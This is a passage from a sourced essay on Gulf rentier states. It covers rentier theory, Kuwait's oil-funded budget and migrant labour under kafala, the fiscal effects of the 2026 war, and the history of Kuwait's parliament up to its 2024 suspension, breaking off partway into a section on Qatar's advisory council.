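# Gulf rentier states: governments that do not depend on their citizens' labor or taxes

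## What a rentier state is and how the six Gulf monarchies are paid for

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents paid by foreigners and distributes the money at home. In economics, rent is income from owning a scarce resource, such as land, a mine or an oilfield, as opposed to a wage or profit earned by producing something. The usual examples are the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Their governments get most of their revenue from selling oil and gas abroad. Foreigners do most of the work, while citizens pay little tax and many of them draw a public salary.

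Political scientists have argued about these states for half a century because their citizens have less leverage over the government. People elsewhere have put pressure on governments by refusing to pay taxes or refusing to work, but a government with enough oil money can do without most of its citizens' taxes and much of their labor. It is harder to tell whether citizens influence these governments in other ways. That question also matters outside the Gulf, because other governments might be in a comparable position if AI did most paid work.

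### Rent from abroad

The modern definition of a rentier state comes from the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy, who wrote in 1970 about Iran under the shah. He defined it as a state that regularly receives substantial external rent, meaning "rentals paid by foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Hanieh 2015, *Capital, Labor, and State*). Mahdavy worried that a government with such an income, able to spend heavily without taxing anyone, might fund consumption and neglect industry, though it could choose to invest in factories and schools instead.

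*The Rentier State* (1987), edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, applied the idea to politics. In his own chapter, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987), an Egyptian economist who later became his country's prime minister, set four conditions. Rent must predominate in the economy, which is a matter of judgment, since every economy contains some. It must come from abroad, because rent that one resident pays another only moves money within an economy that others keep productive. Only a few people may take part in generating the rent, while the majority distribute or spend it. Finally, the government must be its main recipient.

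Beblawi's condition about numbers excludes countries that live from tourism. They also sell a gift of nature to foreigners, but they need waiters, drivers and builders to do so. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by his figures, oil supplied more than 90 percent of budget revenue and at least 95 percent of exports, but employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of the labor force. Oil still provides over 90 percent of government revenue in Kuwait, according to Arab News' *‘Biggest crisis for oil sector’* (2026).

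Luciani distinguished production states from allocation states. A production state taxes its domestic economy, so it has a reason to want that economy to grow. An allocation state receives money from abroad and distributes it, so its income does not depend on how well local businesses do. Luciani concluded, in a passage quoted in Gray's *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*, that an allocation state does not need anything that deserves to be called economic policy, since "all it needs is an expenditure policy".

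Oil is only one source of rent. *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* (Daoud, 2026) also includes foreign aid, tolls on trade routes such as the Suez Canal, land sales and the returns of sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that governments own. Of these, fund returns matter most for the Gulf. Dividends from shares in foreign companies come from abroad, take few people to collect and go to the government, so they meet the definition as well as oil revenue does. A Gulf state could therefore, in principle, stop selling oil and remain a rentier state.

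### The exchange that theorists predict

A government that depends on taxes has to find out what people earn and persuade or force them to hand over part of it every year. This gives taxpayers something to bargain with, and Beblawi traced the beginnings of democracy to such bargains, citing the slogan "no taxation without representation". Foreign rent removes the need to tax, so the occasion for the bargain disappears and an oil state's budget becomes a list of money to spend. With virtually no taxes, Beblawi wrote, citizens are far less demanding about political participation.

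The spending in turn makes citizens depend on the government, in several ways that Beblawi described. Any citizen without a business or a private employer could reasonably hope for a government job, and most got one, whether or not the ministry needed them. He remarked that civil servants tended to see being present in the office as their main duty. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the government buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to the market, and Qatar and the UAE later adopted the system. Laws required foreign companies to sell through local agents, which gave merchants a share of the trade in cars and trucks. During a boom on the Kuwaiti stock market, the government reserved shares in new companies for every citizen, and people who did not want theirs sold the entitlement.

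Carnegie Endowment (2018) uses the phrase "authoritarian bargains" to describe rulers providing welfare, jobs and security in return for political compliance. The word "bargain" can mislead, because nobody negotiated the terms, and citizens who think the government has broken them have no court or election in which to enforce them. Scholars infer the bargain because the state pays and most people stay quiet, but people may stay quiet for other reasons.

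The American political scientist Michael Ross distinguished some of those reasons in 2001. His "rentier effect" is the one described above, in which low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for accountability, meaning a government's duty to explain its acts to someone who can penalize it. His "repression effect" is that rent also pays for police and soldiers. His "modernization effect" is that oil wealth holds back education, specialized occupations and the growth of cities, which have produced democratic movements elsewhere. The three are hard to tell apart from outside because each results in little visible protest. Hanieh describes another mechanism from the literature, in which tribes, sects and business families have little reason to unite because they compete for access to money the ruling family controls.

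Scholars dispute whether oil causes autocracy. Ross found a link between the two, but later work that Gray cites questioned that link in Latin America. Hanieh objects that rentier state theory treats the state as independent of the owning and working classes.

### Taxes, and who pays them

Gulf governments levy more taxes now than when Beblawi wrote. Several, including Saudi Arabia, have introduced a value-added tax (VAT), a charge on purchases that both citizens and foreigners pay. The UAE has taxed corporate profits at 9 percent since June 2023, and Oman has planned an income tax. The Emirati scholar Abdulkhaleq Abdulla sees such measures as a sign that the region has moved past rentierism.

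Daoud disagrees, and his figures are persuasive. Taxes in the Gulf raise less than 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), against about 25 percent in advanced economies and over 15 percent in emerging ones. When he wrote, in late 2024, Kuwait and Qatar had still not introduced VAT, although all six states were supposed to introduce it together. Using estimates by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he also calculates that the oil price the Gulf as a whole needs to pay for its imports and the money foreign workers send home rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024. By that measure, the Gulf grew more dependent on oil while its governments were promising to end that dependence.

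Rulers have also tried to reassure citizens about the new taxes, which suggests that they fear a public reaction. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, described the taxes as a way to recover cash from foreigners and spend it on schools, health care and citizens' salaries. Kuwait's government considered raising petrol prices for foreign residents only. Even a population that pays almost nothing therefore seems to have some influence over what the state charges.

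### Foreign labor and the sponsorship system

Oilfields need few workers, but the building sites, hospitals, shops and private homes that oil money pays for need many. In Kuwait, about 3.2 million migrant workers make up around 70 percent of the population and 85 percent of the labor force, according to Ibrahima Guisse, a member of a United Nations committee that examined the country in August 2026 (UN Geneva, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination*). Citizens are an even smaller share of the population in Qatar and the UAE, but a majority in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

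These workers are employed under a system called kafala, Arabic for "sponsorship". A foreign worker's right to live in the country depends on a sponsor, the kafil, who is usually the employer, so someone who leaves a job may lose the right to stay. The rules differ from state to state and change often. In Kuwait, according to Guisse, a worker cannot change jobs or sectors without the first employer's approval, and since July 2025 foreigners in the private sector have also needed their employer's permission to leave the country. The interior ministry has wide powers to deport people, and Guisse cited reports that it deported around 40,000 migrants in 2025. Kuwait's delegation replied that it used administrative deportation only in grave cases, after careful consideration, and that the state was developing contracts that would make it easier for workers to transfer.

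Kafala also turns individual citizens into rentiers. Beblawi described nationals who let foreigners practice a trade under their names and took a share of the proceeds, though they contributed only their nationality.

Foreign workers could stop the economy by striking, but they have no vote and can lose their residence if they strike. Citizens are more secure, but fewer of them do work that the government could not get from someone else. The exceptions are those who staff the ministries and hold many of the posts in the state oil companies. Young citizens who cannot find a public job have less security and less leverage.

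### One barrel through Kuwait's budget

Kuwait has so little income besides oil that one can trace the money almost barrel by barrel. A refinery in Asia that bought a barrel of Kuwaiti crude in the fiscal year from April 2025 to March 2026 would have paid about $67. This figure is calculated from a forecast by the rating agency Fitch, reported in Arab News' *Fitch affirms Kuwait’s AA- rating on strong external assets*, that the price would rise 21 percent to $81.40 in the next fiscal year. The state oil company collects the payment, and what remains after its costs belongs to the government.

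Kuwait's revenue for the 2025-2026 fiscal year was 16.457 billion dinars, according to Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says*. The deficit was 7.14 billion, up from 1.05 billion the year before, according to the finance ministry statement reported in Kuwait News' *المالية* (2026). Spending must therefore have been about 23.6 billion. The government spent about 1.43 dinars for every dinar it took in, and had to cover the difference from savings or loans. Only the last month of that fiscal year fell within the war with Iran, so these figures mostly reflect peacetime.

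Fitch puts salaries and subsidies at 81 percent of Kuwaiti spending. That is about $78 of the $96 spent, more than the barrel sold for. Roughly $18 was left for everything else, including roads and power stations.

A Kuwaiti clerk in a ministry receives part of the $78 as a monthly salary and part as subsidized petrol, electricity and water. Health care is free for citizens, while most foreigners must pay an insurance fee to get or renew a visa. The state also allots plots or houses to Kuwaiti families and lends them money to build. If migrant workers are 70 percent of the population, about 1.4 million other people live in Kuwait, nearly all of them citizens. Salaries and subsidies total some 19 billion dinars, or almost 14,000 dinars (about $45,000) for each of these 1.4 million people, children included. This is a crude estimate, and the true amount is lower because the government employs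 foreigners too and foreign households also use subsidized power.

These proportions help explain why reform is slow. To close the gap through spending cuts, a government would have to cut almost entirely from payments that its citizens regard as theirs. The budget assumes a reduction in subsidies, but Fitch expects little progress on them. In the theory's terms, the state has bought its citizens' acquiescence with payments that current oil income no longer covers, and it is reluctant to test how they would respond to smaller ones.

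### Richer and poorer rentiers, and "late rentierism"

Kuwait is close to one end of the range. Saudi Arabia forecasts 2027 revenue of 1.2 trillion riyals, or about $320 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia plans to cut budget deficit in 2027 despite war* (2026). This is around six times Kuwait's revenue in 2025–26, but Saudi Arabia has more than ten times as many citizens and gets a larger share of its revenue from taxes. Gray writes that Saudi oil income per head never returned to its 1970s level, even in the boom of 2003 to 2008, because the population had roughly doubled since 1980. Savings are also uneven. Fitch expects the Kuwaiti state's net foreign assets to reach 668 percent of GDP in 2026, while Bahrain has small savings and large debts.

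The politics of the six monarchies do not follow these differences, which suggests that rent does not buy obedience in any simple way. Gray points out that Kuwait had an assertive parliament when the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which also lived on oil, had almost no democratic institutions. He adds that politics in the region became somewhat more plural during the boom of the 2000s, the opposite of what the early theory would have predicted.

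His remedy is the idea of late rentierism. The late rentier state still lives on rent and still gives no one the power to remove its rulers, but it cannot ignore society, as Luciani's allocation state supposedly could. Gray lists five features:

- It is undemocratic, yet it allows some pluralism, such as a weak legislature, and responds to basic social demands.
- It opens itself to world trade and investment while protecting local business families.
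- It has an active economic policy and tries to create jobs outside oil.
- It owns the main companies itself and runs the important ones professionally.
- It plans for the day when the oil runs out, above all through sovereign wealth funds.

The causes Gray gives are mostly bad experiences. Governments wasted much of the windfall of the 1970s, then faced low oil prices from the mid-1980s until about 2000, while more young people looked for work every year and Islamist opponents were ready to exploit their discontent. Gray's example of the response is Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the UAE. It built a business in trade, property, transport and finance, and its middle class and wealthy families took a share as investors, officials and go-betweens. Gray thinks the rulers were trying to reproduce the features of an oil economy without the oil.

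Gray usefully separates responsiveness from accountability. A responsive government changes its policy in the direction that citizens want, whether or not anyone could punish it for refusing. Gray's states do that, at least sometimes, because they are concerned for their own survival. But his category is rather broad. He applies it to all six monarchies over two decades, with and without parliaments, and it is hard to say what a Gulf government would have to do to fall outside it. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on*, a review of the field from the United Arab Emirates University, puts Kuwait much closer to the classical model than Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the UAE are. It also finds that the Gulf governments have committed themselves further to distributing rent since the Arab uprisings of 2011.

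### What the war of 2026 did to the money

On 28 February 2026, war began between Iran and the United States and Israel, and Iran also fired missiles and drones at the Gulf monarchies. The economic damage came mainly through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that carries most Gulf oil and gas to the ocean. A ceasefire in April, which the IMF recorded in its outlook that month, collapsed in mid-July. The National's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026) reports that oil and gas production in the exporting countries directly affected fell from 33 million barrels a day in February to about 19 million in May. Arab News' *From war shock to comeback*, citing the same IMF outlook, reports that the lost supply had reached 1.8 billion barrels by July, more than in the oil shock of 1973 or the Gulf War of 1990. By September, crude shipments had recovered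 to just over three quarters of their pre-war level.

High prices compensated only the states that could still export their oil and gas. Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked at $114 a barrel in May and stood near $100 in September. Oman's coast lies outside the strait. Saudi Arabia sent an estimated 60 to 70 percent of its exports through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and the UAE also had other routes, but Kuwait had no way around the strait. Qatar sells mostly liquefied natural gas, which it ships by tanker, and its second-quarter oil and gas revenue was 97 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Oman finances strengthen as high oil prices offset regional conflict impact* (2026).

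The table lists these export routes alongside taxes and citizen populations. The budget column comes from the consultancy Capital Economics, as cited in the Khaleej Times report. The growth forecasts come from the IMF, as cited in The National's *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (2026). The tax entries are based on Daoud and describe late 2024.

| State | Citizens in the population | Main taxes | Exports that avoid Hormuz | Budget balance, 2026 against 2025 | Growth forecast for 2026 |
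|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Majority | VAT, on all buyers | Pipeline to the Red Sea | Worse by about 2% of GDP | −3.3% |
| UAE | Small minority | VAT, on all buyers; 9% on company profits | Some | Better | −3.9% |
| Qatar | Small minority | No VAT | None for liquefied gas | Worse by up to 10% of GDP | −15.6% |
| Kuwait | About 30% | No VAT | None | Worse by about 5% of GDP | −16.7% |
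| Bahrain | Just under half | VAT, on all buyers | Few | Worse by about 5% of GDP | −11.3% |
| Oman | Majority | VAT, on all buyers | Nearly all | Better | +4.1% |

The UAE stands out in the table because its economy is shrinking while its public finances improve. Higher energy prices have more than made up for a limited disruption to its exports, and its oil output rose after it left the producers' group OPEC earlier in the year. This clearly illustrates Luciani's claim that an allocation state does not depend on its domestic economy, though it covers only one year. The IMF expects the six states' combined deficit to widen from 0.8 to 2.3 percent of GDP. All these forecasts deserve caution because Gulf governments publish little about their spending and the estimates differ. In Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027*, the research firm BMI expects Qatar's balance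 to worsen by less than 4 percent of GDP, while Capital Economics says it could worsen by 10 percent.

A collapse of rent on this scale tests Luciani's 1994 suggestion that a fiscal crisis could push a rentier state toward political reform, since a government that has to ask its citizens for money may have to offer them something in exchange. So far the governments have found the money elsewhere, partly from foreign assets bought with earlier oil revenue. Saudi Arabia has sold bonds, and plans to reduce its deficit from 245 billion riyals in 2026 to about 191 billion in 2027. Kuwait passed a law that allows the government to borrow from its largest savings fund, the Future Generations Fund. Kuwait's official accounts, which exclude investment income, show a deficit of about 19 percent of GDP in the current fiscal year. Fitch includes that income and calculates a surplus of 1.7 percent.

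Bahrain has no such reserve. It received financial support from the UAE in April. Capital Economics thinks that without further help from its neighbors, Bahrain would have to devalue its currency and would probably default on its debts.

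## Kuwait's elected parliament and its suspension in 2024

For most of the past six decades, Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf, which early rentier theorists would not have expected in a state with so much oil money. Deputies in the National Assembly questioned ministers, forced some of them out of office and rejected bills the government badly wanted. The ruling family, the Al Sabah, closed the Assembly in 1976, again in 1986, and most recently in May 2024.

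### Powers under the 1962 constitution

Article 80 of the constitution provides for fifty deputies, elected directly by secret ballot (Election Access, *Kuwaiti Constitution (1962)*). Kuwait bans political parties (TRT World, *Kuwait's Parliament dissolved again, new polls in coming months*), so candidates run as individuals and meet voters at diwaniyas, regular gatherings in private homes. The emir, Kuwait's hereditary ruler, appoints the prime minister and, on the prime minister's recommendation, the other ministers. Ministers, including unelected ones, sit in the Assembly and vote on bills.

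The number of ministers may not exceed a third of the number of deputies, so there can be at most 16. If one of them also holds an elected seat, the chamber has 65 voting members, and a bill needs 33 votes when everyone attends. The cabinet has 16 votes and needs 17 more from the other 49 deputies, so a government could pass its laws with the support of about a third of the elected members.

The National Assembly can remove a minister through a vote of no confidence, which may follow a formal questioning called an interpellation. Only the 50 elected deputies can vote, not the ministers, and a simple majority of 26 is enough. In *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly*, the political scientist Michael Herb (2016) considers this rule the main reason the Assembly had more influence than any other in the Gulf. Bahrain requires two thirds of its lower house, and the other four Gulf monarchies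 have no such vote.

Herb adds that the Assembly had never won a vote of no confidence, but several ministers had resigned because they expected to lose one. Counting only successful votes would therefore miss this influence.

Deputies had two other powers over the ruling family. No law could take effect without the Assembly's approval, and a majority had to accept the emir's choice of crown prince. Deputies could force ministers out but could not choose their successors. The emir could dissolve a hostile Assembly, but Article 107 then required him to hold an election within two months, and voters could re-elect the same deputies.

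### What deputies won and what they stopped

The 1985 elections gave the opposition a majority for the first time. Opposition deputies forced out a minister from a family closely related to the Al Sabah and began to formally question several other ministers, Herb writes. The ruling family closed the Assembly the next year.

In later decades, conflict with deputies often led the entire cabinet to resign. In January 2023 the prime minister, a son of the emir, submitted his government's resignation over friction with parliament, three months after taking office. The cabinet named that April was the seventh in three years, according to TRT World's *Kuwait political crisis deepens as parliament dissolved, elections expected*.

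Deputies had more effect on policy through what they refused to pass. The US Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025) describes several of these refusals. The Assembly stopped renewing the law that let the government issue debt. This shut Kuwait out of international capital markets, so the government had to cover its deficits from the General Reserve Fund, one of the state's savings funds. Citing inflation and likely public anger, deputies also rejected the value-added tax that the Gulf states had agreed on in 2017. They blocked cuts to public salaries and subsidies, and they made their approval of crown princes conditional on concessions.

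It is harder to show that deputies won new benefits for citizens. A 2008 United States embassy cable, published by WikiLeaks, describes a monthly raise of 120 dinars (about $450) for Kuwaitis and 50 dinars for non-Kuwaitis. According to the cable, public salaries had been a major concern of the previous parliament and of great interest to the public, while bills on labor reform, privatization and terrorism made no progress. But the government attributed the raise to the rising cost of living, and a ruler who feared discontent might have granted it without a parliament. The refusals are better evidence of influence, because the government had said what it wanted and did not get it.

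### Why Kuwait got a parliament

In 1990 Jill Crystal compared Kuwait with Qatar and traced the difference between them to their merchants, who before oil were strong and independent in Kuwait but few and weak in Qatar. Herb tested this explanation by comparing Kuwait with other Gulf ports. In the first decade of the twentieth century, steamers called 34 times at Kuwait, 50 times at Dubai and 65 times at Manama, the capital of Bahrain. All three towns had sizable merchant classes, and in 1938 merchants in all three demanded a legislative council. Only Kuwait later had a powerful parliament, so the size of the merchant class cannot be the whole explanation.

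The timing does not fit well either. Kuwait's rulers had once depended on contributions from merchants, but Mubarak al-Sabah, who ruled in the early twentieth century, built a customs house and started to levy taxes. Herb thinks this income, together with money from pearling and date plantations, made Mubarak's autocracy possible. The case complicates the slogan that links taxation to representation, because Kuwait's merchants lost their leverage once the ruler could tax them instead of asking them for money.

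In 1938 the merchants and most of the ruling family, with British support, forced the ruler to accept a legislative council. British officials withdrew their support once the council tried to take control of the oil revenue, and the ruler shut it down in 1939. Sean Yom, another political scientist, traces a lasting alliance between the rulers and the merchants to these years. Herb objects that the merchants lost. After 1939 members of the Al Sabah took over most of the senior government posts, and they ruled with few constraints for two decades.

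Herb attributes the change to the threat from Iraq. Kuwait declared independence on 19 June 1961, and within a week the Iraqi prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed it as part of Iraq. The Soviet Union kept Kuwait out of the United Nations. Kuwait's enemies described it as a family with a patch of oil-rich land under British protection, and its rulers needed Britain and Egypt to defend it. In July the emir, Abdullah al-Salim, sent a delegation around the Arab capitals to show that Kuwaitis supported his family. The delegates reported that giving citizens a share in government would "take away a weapon that is often used against us". On 26 August the emir began preparing elections for a constitutional convention, and Kuwait had its constitution by the end of 1962.

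The threat explains why Kuwait got an assembly but not why the assembly got so much power. Herb attributes part of that power to the emir, Abdullah al-Salim. The drafting committee consisted of four members of the merchant elite and the emir's son, Sheikh Saad, who tried to raise the threshold for a vote of no confidence from 26 deputies to two thirds, or 34. Another member appealed directly to the emir, who sided against his son.

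The family's commitment weakened after Qasim fell in 1963 and Abdullah al-Salim died in 1965. The interior ministry rigged at least one district in the 1967 election. The family then closed the Assembly from 1976 to 1981 and reopened it hoping that new deputies would agree to reduce its powers, but they did not. After closing the Assembly again in 1986, the emir replaced it with a National Council that had little authority. Kuwaitis elected the council's members in spring 1990, a few months before Iraq invaded. At a meeting in Jeddah during the occupation, opposition leaders demanded the return of the 1962 constitution in exchange for supporting the Al Sabah. The American government also wanted some sign of democracy in the country its soldiers were about to liberate. Kuwait elected a new Assembly in October 1992.

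Twice an Iraqi threat to Kuwait's existence came just before a political opening, and Herb makes a strong case that the two are connected, but it has weaknesses. Abdullah al-Salim had chaired the legislative council of 1938, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*, and other leading figures from that council helped shape the constitution. Despite its defeat in 1939, the council may therefore have had more lasting influence than Herb allows. His best reply is that Abdullah al-Salim had ruled since 1950 and did little to share power until Iraq threatened him.

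Bahrain is another difficulty for the theory. Iran claimed the island until 1970, and Bahrain opened an elected parliament in 1973, but the ruling family closed it two years later. Since then, fear of Iran has made Bahrain's Sunni rulers less willing to share power with a mostly Shia population. An outside threat seems to help a parliament only where the rulers expect their citizens to side with them. Herb accepts this, but it means that only two episodes in one country support the theory.

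The Assembly also outlasted the danger, staying open for thirteen years after Qasim's fall and for 21 years after the American invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003. Herb explains the later period by arguing that institutions create their own supporters. Kuwaiti politicians owed their careers to elections, and many citizens took pride in a parliament that their neighbors lacked. Herb also thinks citizens' demands were necessary, though such demands were common elsewhere in the Gulf and did not produce a parliament on their own.

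### State employees with a vote

Herb's *The Wages of Oil* (2014) compares Kuwait with the UAE to examine how a parliament affects a rich oil economy. His answer depends on how citizens of the two countries earn a living. A Kuwaiti who wants a government job registers with the Civil Service Commission, which assigns applicants to ministries. Between 1999 and the end of 2006, about 98,000 eligible citizens applied and 78,000 received positions. In the system's first years, nearly every applicant who did not get a position was a woman with a high school education or less.

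The government hires according to the number of graduates, and Kuwaitis call the resulting idleness "masked unemployment". The Assembly first investigated the problem in 1963, the year the Assembly opened. In 2007–08 the average Kuwaiti government employee earned 827 dinars a month, or roughly $36,000 a year. Herb writes that many citizens regard such a salary as their monthly payment from a national oil fund.

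Herb (2009) argues in *A Nation of Bureaucrats* that these voters have little reason to care whether private business prospers. If an investor opens a hotel in a country with ordinary taxes, the government collects revenue from it and some citizens find work there. A hotel in Kuwait would mostly employ foreigners and pay little tax. A ministry clerk would gain almost nothing from the hotel but would gain directly from government spending on salaries. Kuwaiti deputies represent people like this clerk, which Herb thinks is why the Assembly became an obstacle to private-sector growth. The old merchant families, whose ancestors had demanded a legislature in 1938, grew disenchanted with the Assembly.

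Citizens of the UAE have little political voice, and policy reflects the interests of business owners, above all the ruling families. These owners profit from growth even when foreigners do nearly all the work. In 2016, when citizens had fallen to just over a tenth of the population, Herb concluded that a Kuwaiti-style parliament would become harder to introduce as their share shrank. It would represent a small minority whose interests conflicted with those of everyone employed in the non-oil economy.

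The comparison helps explain the Assembly's long defense of salaries and subsidies, but rulers without a parliament have handed out government jobs just as freely. At most, Kuwaiti deputies made those jobs harder to take away. *The Wages of Oil* also reports that 88 percent of working citizens in the UAE had public-sector jobs in 2008, as did 92 percent in Qatar in 2010. The share in Kuwait was around 80 percent, and the state supplemented the pay of many of the rest.

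Kuwait's slow growth may also have less to do with who the voters were than with the deputies' powers. Deputies could block a cabinet but never had to form one, so they bore no responsibility for the results. This arrangement might have produced deadlock even if most Kuwaitis had worked in private companies. Herb also describes this problem, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate its effect from that of public employment. The closure of the Assembly in 2024 provides some further evidence, because it removed the deputies but left state employees in their jobs.

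### The suspension of 10 May 2024

Kuwait held ten elections in the eighteen years after 2006, and only one Assembly completed its four-year term, according to Arab Center Washington DC. The Constitutional Court annulled election results on procedural grounds in 2012, 2013 and 2023. Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah took over many of the duties of his ailing brother, the emir, in 2021. When he announced a dissolution in June 2022, he warned that a return to the old quarrels would bring "other measures of heavy impact". He became emir in December 2023.

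Voters elected three Assemblies in the following two years and kept choosing many of the same deputies. The emir dissolved one of these Assemblies in February 2024 over statements by its members that he considered offensive. TRT World's *Kuwait's Emir Sheikh Meshal accepts government's resignation* reported a turnout of 62 percent in the election of 4 April. The prime minister then declined to lead another government, and the emir postponed the first session of the new Assembly to 14 May.

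The new Assembly never met. In a televised speech on 10 May, the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for "a period not exceeding four years", as Naar (2024) reported in *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends some constitutional articles*. The Arab Center counts seven suspended articles, including Article 51, under which the emir shares legislative power with the Assembly; Article 79, which requires the Assembly's approval for laws; Article 107, which sets a two-month deadline for elections; and Article 181, which prohibits suspending the constitution except under martial law. State television announced that the emir and the cabinet would take over the Assembly's powers, according to Oman Observer's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament* (2024).

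The emir cited the long deadlock to justify the decision. He spoke of "unimaginable, unbearable difficulties" and said he would not let anyone exploit democracy to destroy the state. He also criticized past governments for committing violations under pressure from deputies (The Times Kuwait, *Kuwait's National Assembly dissolved, constitution articles suspended for four years*). He promised a comprehensive review of the democratic process during the suspension.

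The deadlock was real, though the emirs had appointed every cabinet involved. The succession probably mattered too. In the same speech, the emir accused unnamed politicians of interfering in the choice of a crown prince. He had to name one within a year of taking office, and the Assembly would have had to vote on his choice. On 1 June, three weeks after the closure, he chose Sabah al-Khalid al-Sabah, a former prime minister, who took his oath before the cabinet the next day.

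Kuwaitis reacted quietly, and in the weeks that followed the Arab Center saw nothing like the mass demonstrations of 2011 and 2012. Many people may have been tired of the quarrels, but most probably did not blame the Assembly alone, since voters had just re-elected the deputies who took part in them. People may also have been afraid, because after 2012 the authorities had jailed people for Twitter posts and stripped several opposition members of their citizenship, as Herb recorded. Silence in the first months was also a poor guide to what would come later. During the closures of the 1970s and 1980s, former deputies and civic groups took years to build pressure, and their largest campaign began only in 1989. New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait's Parliament* cited this history as a reason to think that the Assembly might recover again.

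Herb wrote in 2016 that a ruling family finds it harder to take back freedoms than never to grant them. He also observed that senior sheikhs had talked for two decades about closing the Assembly without doing so. In 2024 the emir closed it and faced few immediate consequences. This is consistent with Herb's view that the Iraqi threat had protected the Assembly, but it suggests that he overestimated how well public attachment would protect it once that threat had passed.

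### Governing by decree

Since May 2024 the emir and his ministers have made law without a vote. *Kuwait navigates unchartered political territory*, from the Middle East business publication MEED, reports that reviving oil projects was among the government's first priorities. Borrowing was another long-standing dispute. In early 2021, when the previous emir suspended the Assembly's sessions for a month, the Middle East Institute's *Kuwait's fractious politics undermine much-needed fiscal measures* said that new debt and withdrawals from the Future Generations Fund could fund the state for another year or two. The table compares the main disputes with what has happened since. The entries on borrowing, value-added tax and spending draw on the budget figures in the previous section.

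| Matter | While the Assembly sat | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Deputies refused to renew the debt law | A new law lets the government borrow from the Future Generations Fund |
| Oil projects and public contracts | Conflict with the cabinet caused long delays, including to the Al-Zour refinery | The tenders agency began meeting three days a week in July 2024 |
| Value-added tax | Deputies rejected it | Kuwait still had none in late 2024 |
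| Public salaries | Deputies prevented cuts | Salaries and subsidies make up 81 percent of spending |
| Subsidies | Deputies prevented cuts | The budget assumes a reduction, but Fitch expects little progress |

The government acted where citizens would pay little or would pay only later. It has been much more cautious about their salaries and subsidized electricity, although deputies can no longer stop it. Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* puts public wages and subsidies at 71 percent of the budget in 2020–21, when Kuwait still had a parliament. The current share is higher, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same items.

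If deputies had been the only obstacle to cuts, the government would probably have made more of them in the two years since the Assembly was suspended. The rulers apparently have their own reasons to protect these payments, as rulers do in Qatar and the UAE. They may fear the reaction of state employees. The government can also draw on savings to postpone cuts, and the war of 2026 was a bad time to reduce anyone's income. Closing the Assembly was therefore not enough to make the government cut citizens' benefits, but this does not show that Kuwaitis have kept their influence.

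The emir has been less cautious about citizenship and the right to vote. Alongside a campaign that has stripped tens of thousands of people of their nationality, he issued Decree-Law 79 in August 2026, which Arab Times covered in *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). Naturalized citizens already could not stand for election, but they could vote once they had held Kuwaiti nationality for thirty years. Kuwait News reported that under the decree they can never vote. The decree had no immediate effect because Kuwait was not holding elections, but it reduces the electorate for any future Assembly.

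The Iraqi invasion led the ruling Al Sabah family to reopen the Assembly, but Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026 did not lead the emir to do the same. The difference between the two threats matters for Herb's argument. Iraq denied that Kuwait was a country, so the Al Sabah had to show the world that Kuwaitis wanted one. Iran's attacks were part of a wider war, and Kuwait's rulers did not need an election to win foreign support against Iran.

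The courts have not reversed the suspension. In June 2026, according to Kuwait News, a committee of the Constitutional Court upheld the law suspending the Assembly's internal rules when it rejected a challenge in a case about a Civil Service Council decision. In November, Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026) carried a state news agency tribute describing the constitution as the social contract between ruler and people. The emir's four-year limit expires in May 2028. Until then, with Article 107 suspended, he has no deadline for an election, and International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) found no clear mechanism for bringing the Assembly back.

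## Advisory councils and limited elections in Qatar, the UAE, Oman and Saudi Arabia

Almost six months after Kuwait's emir closed the National Assembly, Qatari citizens voted in a referendum to stop electing members of their Shura Council. They had elected them only once, in 2021. The Shura Council is an advisory council, which debates and advises but cannot by itself make law or remove ministers. The UAE, Oman and Saudi Arabia have similar councils, which differ mainly in how members get their seats. Any influence these councils give citizens must work differently from the influence Kuwaiti deputies had.

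### Qatar's constitution and its electoral law

Qatar's rulers have appointed a Shura Council since 1972. In 2003, 96.6 percent of voters approved a permanent constitution that promised an elected council, according to the *GCC Political Participation Index* (2025), an annual survey by the London research institute Gulf House. Under Article 77, which appears in International IDEA's *Election type*, voters would elect 30 of its 45 members by secret ballot and the emir would appoint the other 15.

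Qatar's government promised national elections in 2007, 2010, 2011 and 2017 but held none of them (Human Rights Watch's *Qatar Election Law Exposes Discriminatory Citizenship*, 2021). In November 2020 the emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, announced a vote for the following year. He later said that he had "refused to let provisions in the constitution remain awaiting implementation", although some loyal citizens had reservations (Gulf News' *Qatar referendum to vote on scrapping Shura Council elections*).

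Qatar's new council had fairly strong formal powers. It could propose laws, reject the budget and dismiss ministers, according to Human Rights Watch. But it had no authority over the bodies that set defense, security, economic and investment policy. Qatar's income comes mainly from gas exports and from investing the proceeds, so excluding economic and investment policy left out much of what a parliament there would want to examine.

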